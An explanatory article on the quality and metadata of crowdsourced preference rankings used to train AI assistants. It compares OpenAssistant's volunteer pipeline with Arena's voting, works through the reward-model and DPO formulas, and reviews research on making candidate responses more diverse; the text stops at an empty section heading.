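# Quality and Metadata of Crowdsourced Ranking Data for Training AI Assistants

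## What a ranking record is and how an assistant learns from it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT begin as language models, programs that continue a text with whatever is likely to come next. Developers then train them further, partly on human comparisons, in which people read two or more responses to the same prompt and rank them by preference. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A ranking record stores one such comparison. The person who made the comparison is the ranker, and a collection of ranking records is a preference dataset.

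Here is one from February 2023. A volunteer on the website of OpenAssistant, a public project to build an open AI assistant, asked for a short introduction to the economic term "monopsony", with labour-market examples and citations. The next day three other volunteers wrote answers. All three open with nearly the same definition (a market with a single buyer). Volunteers then ranked them, and the top two look like this in the published data:

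| Stored with the answer | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, counting from 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Number of reviews | 3 | 3 |
| Spam label | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity score from a classifier | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| Thumbs-up reactions | 3 | 2 |

The third answer has rank 2 and the same quality rating as the second, so the ranks show the order of the answers but not how much they differ in quality. OpenAssistant also stores each message's language, the time it was written and an anonymous identifier for its author, but no identifier for the rankers. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) computed each rank by merging the rankings of several volunteers.

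Arena is a site where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote on the responses. Each record in its 2023 release contains both models' names, the whole conversation, one visitor's vote, an anonymous identifier for that visitor, language and moderation tags, and a timestamp.

### From a ranking to preference pairs

Training code usually takes responses two at a time, so the developer first breaks each ranking into preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the three monopsony answers give three pairs.

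OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, which yield 6 to 36 pairs. All 36 pairs come from one person's reading of nine texts, and each text appears in eight of them, so a dataset's pair count is a poor guide to how much human judgment it contains. When the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted those examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step fixed the problem.

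The conversion also loses information. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that some early systems recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a plain choice before training. The preferred response is only better than the other, so both may be wrong.

### The reward model

The next step is to train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, a score *r* for a given response to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the outcomes of their matches. It gives the probability that a ranker prefers response A to response B:

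$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference counts. Add 10 to every score and no prediction changes, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response *c* and rejected response *r*, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

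$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the first monopsony answer at 1.2 and the second at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a ranker prefers the first is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the ranker does choose the first, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. Training on this record widens the gap a little. At a gap of 2, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the ranker had clicked the second answer by mistake, the original scores would give a loss of 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for the correct record and 0.69 for the mistaken one. A surprising label therefore changes the gap more than an expected one, whether or not it is right.

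Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the average loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the rankers' split. If 69 of 100 rankers prefer the first response, the gap settles at ln(69/31), which is again 0.8.

Arena fits the same formula to its votes, but it scores whole models and publishes the results as a league table. The formula does not allow for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that Arena therefore counts a tie as one win and one loss, and an outright win as two wins. Visitors can also reject both responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of the vote data, records that outcome as zero, the same as a loss.

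### From the reward model to the assistant

The reward model then replaces the rankers. The assistant writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and too much optimization against its score can produce responses that score well but read badly. The assistant therefore learns from scores on responses that no ranker saw, and any pattern the reward model learned from the pairs, intended or not, affects those scores.

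Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its starting point is that the best trade-off between a high score and staying close to the original model has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π\* is the probability that the ideal assistant gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the same probability for the original model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next move, which is to solve for the reward. That gives β ln(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and the loss contains nothing but the assistant's own probabilities:

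$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

If β = 0.1 and training has so far made the preferred response four times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.21, the probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.59. The loss therefore still pushes the model strongly toward the preferred response.

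*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported that its method, DPO, performed as well as or better than the reinforcement learning methods of its day. Lambert finds that reinforcement learning has since continued to produce better results, though it requires much more infrastructure. For data quality, the choice between them matters less than it might seem, because both learn from the same pairs through the same formula. With DPO, an error in the record reaches the assistant in fewer steps.

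### Who does the ranking

Rankers take part for different reasons. Volunteers want the project to succeed, and OpenAssistant drew more than 13,500 of them. Site visitors want free answers from a good model, and they vote in passing on answers to questions they choose. Paid crowds rank as a job or for a study fee, and whoever pays them can select them, instruct them and decide what they see. For example, OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors a screening test, written instructions and a shared chat room for questions.

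Five public datasets show how ranking records vary. OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote nearly all of the messages, and also labelled and ranked them. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publishes its visitors' votes in batches. One batch, which the site released as LMArena (2025), covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. PRISM links each participant's ratings of model responses to a detailed profile of that person and concentrates on controversial, value-laden subjects. Meta's Community Alignment contains multilingual comparisons from rankers in several countries. For OpenAI's *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four responses to each prompt and then rate or write criteria for a good response.

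### Random error and systematic bias

Rankers misread, get tired and click the wrong button. If these mistakes are equally likely to favour either response, combining many rankings removes most of their effect. For example, if each ranker picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, the majority of eleven independent rankers is right about 92% of the time. The mistakes still pull the measured split towards fifty-fifty, so the reward model learns the right order but too small a gap between the responses.

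In CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' criteria into scores and tested them on new rankings. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's averaged order on about 75% of pairs. Some of what averaging removed was surely honest disagreement rather than error, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate them.

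Collecting more rankings does not reduce systematic bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but rankers' preference for length leads 60% of them to choose the longer one. With 100 rankings, the measured share is 60%, give or take 5 points. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to half a point, but the estimate stays at 60% instead of the correct 50%. The reward model will therefore score the longer response about 0.4 higher (ln(60/40), by the formula above), even though it is no better.

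Researchers disagree about how much of the error in real preference data is of this kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that disagreement is mostly random where rankers share an understanding of the question, hold stable views and answer through a neutral interface, and they think many plain quality comparisons meet these conditions. They doubt that questions of value do. In PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, they found that people's inconsistencies leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent participants reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those figures concern ratings of harm and don't carry over directly to a choice between two explanations of monopsony, but they make it hard to assume that inconsistency averages out.

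### How much human rankings still count

When InstructGPT appeared, human rankings were the only workable source of comparisons. By late 2026, developers also use AI feedback, in which a model picks the better response or grades a response against a written checklist, and automatic checks, in which a program verifies a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. According to the November 2026 version of Lambert's book, most of the innovation is now in training with automatic checks. These checks only work on tasks whose results a program can verify. The final round of training for DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that made this kind of training popular, still combined checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

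AI feedback competes with human rankers more directly. Lambert reports that academic studies find it performs about as well, but that the leading laboratories still consider human preference data a competitive advantage and keep paying for it. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches. People outside the companies don't know what share of the comparisons behind the newest assistants comes from humans. Lambert built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, so this account of closed laboratories is well informed, but nobody has published the measurements that would test it.

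Lambert also warns that AI feedback, though easier to start with, can have systematic side effects on the data. If so, a developer who replaces human rankers with a model may be replacing random error with bias, which is worse at scale. Human rankings are then also useful for checking the automatic ranker. OpenAI compared people's views with the rankings of a GPT-5 model that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

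Public datasets are also limited because, according to Lambert, preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. The monopsony answers don't meet this condition because people wrote them in 2023. Most of Arena's votes don't meet it for any one developer because they concern other companies' models. The open records are probably not what shapes today's leading assistants, but they are the records outsiders can inspect. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

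## How volunteers are recruited, assigned tasks and asked to rank

OpenAssistant's founder, Yannic Kilcher, recruited volunteers through YouTube videos, and LAION, the non-profit that acted as the website's legal contact, asked readers to help build "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". Membership of the project's group on Discord, a chat service, jumped each time a video appeared. Köpf and colleagues trace the large number of Spanish messages to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community.

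Volunteers who logged in could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted toward what the project needed most. They could write a prompt, reply as the user, reply as the assistant, label a message or rank replies. Each task was small and self-contained, so the project kept everything a volunteer had done even if they left after ten minutes. The first release drew on more than 625,000 of these tasks.

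### From prompt to export

The second release contains a finished conversation that starts with the prompt "Why can't we divide by 0?". OpenAssistant stores each conversation as a tree. The prompt is the root, each reply is a branch, and the conversation splits wherever a message has more than one reply.

Volunteers liked writing prompts and submitted far more than the project could use, so it chose prompts by lottery and let at most 100 conversation trees grow at a time. Three volunteers reviewed each prompt for spam and suitability because dozens of later tasks would depend on that prompt. Köpf and colleagues say this review came after the lottery, but the second release includes a file of prompts that had passed review and were still waiting to be drawn, so at least some reviews came first.

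The tree then grew from the division prompt, which under the published settings could receive at most two replies from volunteers playing the assistant. Each reply got one follow-up from a volunteer playing the user (one begins "Math is confusing"), and each follow-up could again receive two replies. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, the target size for a tree. When the site handed out reply tasks, it favoured messages with fewer than two replies. This matters for the ranking data because rankers can't compare a lone reply with anything.

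Three volunteers labelled each reply for spam, rule violations and quality before ranking began. A full nine-message tree has three pairs of responses to rank, one answering the opening prompt and one answering each of the two follow-ups. Each pair needed three rankings, which the project merged into one order before marking the tree as ready for export.

By this count, a full tree takes 45 tasks: nine writing tasks, 27 reviews and nine rankings. These yield three preference pairs. A single InstructGPT contractor could produce 36 pairs, but no second person would judge them.

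The settings also changed during collection. The monopsony prompt from February 2023 has three ranked answers, one more than the later limit allows. The released files include the responses to each prompt but not the number of rankings, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular order from the early weeks combines three people's rankings or some other number.

OpenAssistant published the state of every tree when collection ended:

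| State on 5 November 2023 | Trees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the prompt lottery | 44,550 | 63% |
| Ready for export | 13,854 | 20% |
| Prompt under review | 4,319 | 6% |
| Still growing | 3,102 | 4% |
| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 | 4% |
| Stopped for low quality | 1,708 | 2% |
| In ranking | 20 | under 0.1% |

Most prompts never got an answer. Ranking was not the bottleneck at the end, when its backlog was empty. It may have been earlier, since LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page for programmers, lists a backlog state for ranking.

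The lottery was random, so it shouldn't have favoured any kind of prompt, but the limit on skips could have. The site automatically halted a tree if more than 25 volunteers skipped replying to a message in it. Some of the prompts in halted trees were surely bad, but others may just have been hard, in which case the finished trees lean toward questions that volunteers felt able to answer.

### The written rules for ranking

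LAION's *Ranking assistant replies*, the instruction page for the task, tells rankers that people wrote the replies and asks them to order the replies by how well they follow the project's guidelines. Rankers should compare every reply with the others, not just pick out the best and the worst. They drag the replies into order and can mark all of them as factually wrong. Long replies are cut off until the ranker clicks to expand them, and a ranker who saw only the openings of the three monopsony answers would have had little basis for ordering them.

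The guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Rankers should mark a reply down if it lacks necessary warnings, is hard to read, or buries the requested information in unnecessary detail. They should ignore the reply's length and their own beliefs. A reply that admits not knowing the answer ranks below a correct one and above a wrong one.

This last rule should teach an assistant to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but it only works if rankers can recognise wrong answers. Suppose they recognise 40% of wrong answers and take the rest for correct. They will then rank the wrong answer first in 60% of comparisons between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, even when they follow the rule as well as they can. A reward model trained on these rankings learns to give the wrong answer the higher score.

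The project seems to have recognized this danger only for labels. It told volunteers who labelled a reply to research its accuracy and to skip the rating if they were still unsure, but the ranking rules contain no such advice.

Other rules conflict with each other. A caveat that one ranker considers a necessary warning may look like superfluous detail to another, and the guidelines don't specify how much caution is enough. The guidelines also change what a ranking means. A ranker who prefers a blunt reply but puts the one with proper warnings first has recorded a judgment about the guidelines, not a preference, and training code treats both the same way.

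Köpf and colleagues observed that models trained on the data followed the guidelines to a high degree, but they give no figure. The project originally collected rankings to control quality, filter spam and select the best conversations, and later used them for reward models as well.

### What the points reward

Volunteers earned points for each task, and the site showed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Points also raised a volunteer's level, a sign of veteran status. Harder tasks were worth more, so volunteers earned more points for replying as the assistant than for writing a prompt.

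Much of the reward for writing an assistant reply came later and depended on other volunteers. The writer could gain many more points if others judged that the reply wasn't spam and ranked it highly, and could lose points if they labelled it as spam or voted it down. This gave writers a reason to take care, but also a reason to write what other volunteers would like, which is the same as writing a good answer only if those volunteers check the replies.

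The points gave rankers much less reason to check facts. Köpf and colleagues describe no delayed reward for a careful ranking, and there seems to have been no basis for one, since nobody had a correct order to compare rankings with. If every ranking earns the same points, a ranker who spends twenty seconds deciding which reply sounds better earns fifteen times as many points per hour as one who spends five minutes looking up the facts. A ranker who cared about the leaderboard would therefore skim, and a writer who cared about it would do best with replies that look good on a quick read.

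One volunteer complained at the time that the scoring of labels discouraged thorough fact-checking and so encouraged convincing lies. The same volunteer noted that messages near the root of a tree attracted more reactions, so effort spent on late replies was rewarded less. Another had seen people choose tasks only for the points. A developer cut the weight of new prompts to 0.1, which addressed the surplus of prompts but not the complaint about fact-checking.

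The main tool against bad behaviour, a leaderboard called the "Trollboard", had the same gap. It showed moderators the users whose contributions had drawn the most negative labels, reports and down-votes, which helped a few moderators watch thousands of users. But volunteers saw and reported one another's messages, not their rankings, so someone who wrote nothing and ranked at random would probably not have appeared on it.

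One possible remedy is to reward rankers for agreeing with each other. But people can agree without reading anything, for example if everyone prefers the first reply on the screen. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* treats effort and honesty as the ranker's choices, and proposes a reward scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement. The scheme should satisfy three conditions, one of which concerns stable outcomes in which rankers are uninformed. When the paper appeared, its authors still hoped to prove that the scheme meets all three.

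Points may also undermine volunteers' original reasons for taking part. In *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025), Santy and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on external rewards weakens people's own motivation, and that participation and data quality then decline. They don't object to every incentive, and suggest well-designed online games as one way to get meaningful data.

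OpenAssistant has little evidence of its own about what motivated its volunteers. In a survey of 270 contributors, 95% were glad to have taken part, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. The project advertised the survey on Discord, where people who had lost interest were unlikely to see it. No one compared the site with and without points, so the survey can't separate the effect of the leaderboards from the appeal of the cause.

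Researchers have not settled what keeps volunteers contributing to citizen science, in which members of the public help with research. A workshop report, *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026), calls for research on feedback that adapts to each volunteer's skills and goals. It also warns that tools that raise productivity and retention may give volunteers less chance to learn, and that automated interactions may discourage some of them. OpenAssistant's volunteers received feedback mainly as points and reactions from other users. Rankers received very little feedback because they had no way to learn whether they were ranking well.

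### A vote on Arena

Arena needs no such pipeline, because the same visitor writes the prompt and judges the responses. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it in battle mode, and the visitor votes on which answer "best fits your needs". The site then reveals the models' names, and the visitor can keep chatting.

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, built the site to rank models rather than to collect training data. The group had previously used GPT-4 to grade its own model, Vicuna, but that method did not scale and could not easily add new models to an existing ranking. The site started with several open models, paired at random, a week before LMSYS published its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

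The models' names stay hidden until after the vote so that a model's reputation can't influence it. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper on the site, describes it as free and open to all users. Visitors need no training and don't have to read any guidelines.

Arena's visitors earn no points. They get free answers and, once they vote, find out which model wrote each one. They find this out whichever response they choose and however little they have read, so Arena's incentives, like OpenAssistant's, encourage people to finish the task more than to do it carefully. Visitors do have less reason to vote in bulk, because they have no leaderboard of their own to climb. For the developers whose models they rank, however, a high place on Arena's table is good publicity.

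Needing an answer encourages visitors to vote carefully. Someone who wants to fix a spreadsheet formula will probably try the responses and find out which one works. Someone who typed a riddle to pass the time has less reason to be careful, but their vote counts the same.

### Comparing the two designs

The most important difference is that Arena visitors know why they asked their question, while OpenAssistant rankers judge responses to a stranger's question. OpenAssistant's guidelines told prompt writers to draw on real-life needs, but a ranker can only guess what the person who asked the division question wanted, or how much mathematics they knew. However, people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes in a response. Arena's votes are therefore better evidence of whether a response suited the person who asked than of whether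 it was true. OpenAssistant's rules are meant to favor true responses, but how far they succeeded depends on how much checking volunteers did, which nobody measured.

Written rules let OpenAssistant tell its rankers to ignore length and put accuracy first, and anyone who uses the data can read the standard they were supposed to apply. But this means a small group of organisers decided what a good reply is. Arena leaves that to its visitors, so its votes are closer to what people like, though a vote alone doesn't show whether the visitor chose a reply for its accuracy, tone or neat formatting. Rules seem clearly better for factual questions, provided that rankers follow them, but it is hard to see why the organisers' taste should count for more than the user's when the reply is a poem or a birthday message.

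OpenAssistant required three rankings because individual preferences vary so much. If independent rankers are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. A project that collects 9,000 judgments can therefore label 3,000 pairs with 78% accuracy or 9,000 pairs with 70% accuracy. Arena collects one vote per conversation, which makes sense for a leaderboard, where each model's score averages over thousands of prompts. It may also make sense for training, since a reward model learns from many similar prompts. But with only one vote, Arena can't check whether a second person would have voted the same way on the same responses.

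OpenAssistant released only the merged rank, not the three rankings it collected to produce it. A pair on which all three rankers agreed therefore looks the same as one that split them two to one, so outsiders can't use the repeated rankings to study disagreement. A later project could release the individual rankings with almost no extra work.

Arena also needs much less volunteer work per record. OpenAssistant's first release took about 57 completed tasks for every finished tree, including tasks for prompts and trees that were never finished. On Arena, a visitor produces a complete record in one sitting, and the models write the responses.

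### What became of the platforms

OpenAssistant's first release, in April 2023, contained 161,443 messages, and by 5 November the total was 208,584. Collection had begun in mid-January, so the project gathered roughly 54,000 messages a month before the first release and 7,000 a month after it. New prompts also became rarer. The number of trees grew only from 66,497 to 70,642, and much of the later work went into existing conversations. The slowdown is consistent with volunteers joining for the launch and then leaving, though the files alone can't show why they left.

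Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher said that the dataset had succeeded because other teams were using it for training, but that the project could not justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. LAION now describes the project as concluded.

In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a thread on the project's code site, a user called JuliaBonita blamed the project's problems on poor leadership and long silences, and argued that better communication would have brought funding and support. A reply on behalf of the founders said that they all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over the management. Thousands of people had been willing to write, label and rank, but few offered to run the site unpaid.

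The project's second and last release has 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, up from 10,968 finished trees in the first. OpenAssistant recommends using the finished trees to train reward models.

Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* names Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica as its founders, and says the company tests models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including some unreleased ones. LMArena reported more than 400 models and tens of millions of head-to-head battles. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports 3.5 million votes for about the same number of models as of September 2025. The two figures presumably measure different things, perhaps because many battles end without a vote.

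The company says its users' preferences have changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, but it does share some of the feedback with those developers. Visitors who vote out of curiosity are therefore also supplying data to the companies whose models they compare, which was not the site's purpose in 2023.

Yupp, a similar service, closed in 2026, less than a year after its launch, even though it offered free access to models (TechCrunch, *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto's Chris Dixon*, 2026). It let people compare answers from 800 models and collected their feedback for model makers. Recruitment was not the obvious problem, since Yupp had signed up 1.3 million users, and several AI laboratories were paying customers. Its founders told TechCrunch that "we didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because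 models had improved so quickly.

The chief executive, named as Gupta in Infinity Compliance's account, put much of the blame on the move from chat models to agents, which use tools and outside services to carry out tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Arena faced the same change and is still running, but it does point to a limit of the method. A visitor can compare two explanations of division by zero in a minute, but a fair comparison of two agents that have each spent hours changing a large program may take longer than most volunteers will give.

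## Which responses are compared, and what answers the ranker may give

A ranking shows which of the candidate responses a person preferred, but not whether they would have preferred one that was not offered. If all three monopsony answers had left out the citations the prompt asked for, volunteers could still have put them in order, and the record would not show that anything was missing. The choice of candidate responses therefore limits what a reward model can learn from the rankings.

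### Responses written by people

Volunteers wrote most of OpenAssistant's candidate responses, but 8,576 messages in its first release, about 5%, are synthetic. The true number is probably higher, because some volunteers pasted in ChatGPT output despite a rule against it. The project banned the people it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could not find every case.

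InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses from the model that OpenAI was training, so the reward model learned from the kind of text it would later score. OpenAssistant's reward models learned from human writing but then had to score a model's writing. Köpf and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it helped InstructGPT. They tested two Llama models with 30 billion parameters, one trained only on example conversations and one also trained with reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on a chat test judged by AI (1,068 points against 979) but solved fewer programming problems (15% against 20%). The two models scored almost the same on two other benchmarks.

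The hypothesis is plausible because people and language models make different mistakes. A hurried volunteer writes two lines with a typo, while a language model of 2023 would often write a fluent paragraph containing an invented fact. A reward model trained on volunteers' mistakes therefore has few examples of the mistakes language models make. But OpenAI also had screened, paid contractors and a different base model, so the source of the responses is one of several possible explanations. Before the project closed, the OpenAssistant team planned to test the hypothesis by collecting rankings of their own model's responses.

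### Responses that are too alike

Model-written responses avoid this mismatch, but they tend to resemble each other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular responses, the rankings won't show who would have preferred a religious one, however many are collected.

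A survey commissioned from the polling company YouGov covered 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or a talk with one's mother, and chose one of four responses to each prompt. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The other three differed in values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and the third balanced.

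Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance. The researchers gave each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 point and averaged each person's points on each scale. The scores centred on "balanced" in all five countries, with many people on either side, and differed little between countries.

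The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 open and commercial models. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and placed it on the scale. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of the human scores. This lean was somewhat weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

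Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% by taking the lowest score that any model reached on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. One unusually traditional model would therefore have raised the figure, even if the other 20 models' scores had stayed the same.

It also excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default response. These cases made up 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers reasonably excluded them because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other responses, which gave that side two chances out of four. But the exclusion means that the other 59% are not people who dislike what models write. In the United States, participants chose the default most of the time, though perhaps more for its plain style than for its values.

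The exclusion also leaves little data per person. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Removing 61% of the choices leaves about three per scale. Someone who picked at random three times would score exactly "balanced" only 26% of the time (7 of the 27 possible sequences), so part of the spread between individuals must be chance. The overall average is more reliable. Among the choices that counted, people picked traditional responses about as often as secular ones, and models rarely write traditional responses unprompted.

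The responses in the survey were not independent of the models either, because Llama generated them on instructions to reflect different values. The researchers then hand-picked sets of responses that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. This makes disagreement easier to see, but it doesn't show much about how often values decide people's choices between ordinary responses. The AI judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of these responses, and it may do worse on ordinary ones, which differ less. If the judge tends to read any friendly, inclusive answer as "self-expression", that could place nearly all the models in one corner, which random mistakes could not do.

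The choice of scales matters less for the main argument. The researchers started with four value dimensions from the literature, tested them with about 200 people per country, and prioritized the two on which preferences varied most. Other dimensions may matter as much, but candidate responses that don't cover even two well-known differences in values probably miss finer ones too.

### Making the responses differ

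Developers usually get candidate responses by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in word choice, controlled by a setting called the temperature. On the survey's prompts, a set of four such responses contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these rates, since it varies the wording more than the values. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's responses began "Of course!"

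Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely. In their version, one model writes all four responses at once and is told that they should "represent diverse values", but not which values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, so nearly half still lacked a survival response. One of GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinator now suggested five minutes of work, and another defended slowing down.

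The next experiment tested whether this variety matters in training. The researchers took opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset on controversial subjects, and made three versions of the data. In the first, Llama wrote four ordinary responses to each prompt. The second kept PRISM's original responses, from 21 models. The third had four negatively correlated responses from Llama. The AI judge then simulated a ranker who cares about only one value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table gives the DPO results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge found the trained model's response closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

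| Target value | Ordinary responses, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied responses. The paper concludes that standard methods fail to learn these values from ordinary responses. That is slightly too strong, because PRISM's responses moved the model part of the way toward three of the four values. PRISM's responses also worked better than the new method's for survival values (49% against 43%) when the researchers put examples in the small model's instructions instead of retraining it.

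The reinforcement learning results support the same conclusion but are harder to compare. Some models trained on ordinary responses collapsed into refusals or answered almost everything with "no", so the researchers often had to keep models trained this way closer to their starting point than the others. The collapse suggests that training can fail like this when the reward favors something the candidate responses rarely contain.

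The same judge picked the preferred responses and graded the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, right or wrong. This defence works for the failure with ordinary responses, but the success is less certain because the trained model may have learned surface cues that the judge looks for. The judge also focused far more on values than a person would, since people weigh values against accuracy, tone and length. The researchers call their positive result the weaker one because they showed it only for these two scales.

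Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons. Rankers chose among four responses in each round of a conversation. In the first round, three were negatively correlated and one was a default response, and in later rounds all four were negatively correlated. The instructions told rankers to rely only on their own opinion, whereas OpenAssistant told its rankers to set their beliefs aside. All the responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, so they differ more in values than in ability. A developer who wants to teach accuracy needs candidate responses that differ in accuracy, which a request for diverse values does not provide.

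### What each answer format loses

The ranker's answer must also fit the form on the screen, and each form loses something different when developers convert it to preference pairs:

| Format | What the ranker records | Lost in conversion to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | An order of all the responses | The fact that all the pairs come from one reading |
| Best of four | One favourite | Nothing, but the order of the other three was never recorded |
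| Pairwise choice | The better of two | Nothing, but the size of the difference was never recorded |
| Rating | A number for each response | The absolute level, and often pairs with equal numbers |
| Strength of preference | "Slightly better", "much better" | The strength |
| Tie | Neither is better | The whole comparison, if the developer drops ties |
| Both bad | Neither is acceptable | The rejection |
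| All factually incorrect | An order plus a warning | The warning |

Some of this information loss is avoidable. A full ranking of four responses gives six pairs, while choosing only a favourite gives three, all of which the favourite wins. The strength of a preference can be included in the training loss, −ln σ(*r_c* − *r_r* − *m*), as a margin *m*. A stronger preference gets a larger margin, so the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by more to reach the same loss. For ratings, Lambert describes the common practice of pairing the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. The resulting pair does not record whether the ratings were 5 and 4 or 5 and 1.

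The most serious loss of information in the table is OpenAssistant's warning that every reply is factually incorrect. Köpf and colleagues trained their reward models with a loss function that uses only the ranks, so the best of several wrong answers enters training as a preferred response, just like a correct one. The warning also applies only to the whole set, so a ranker who spots one false reply among two can only put it last.

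### Ratings against choices

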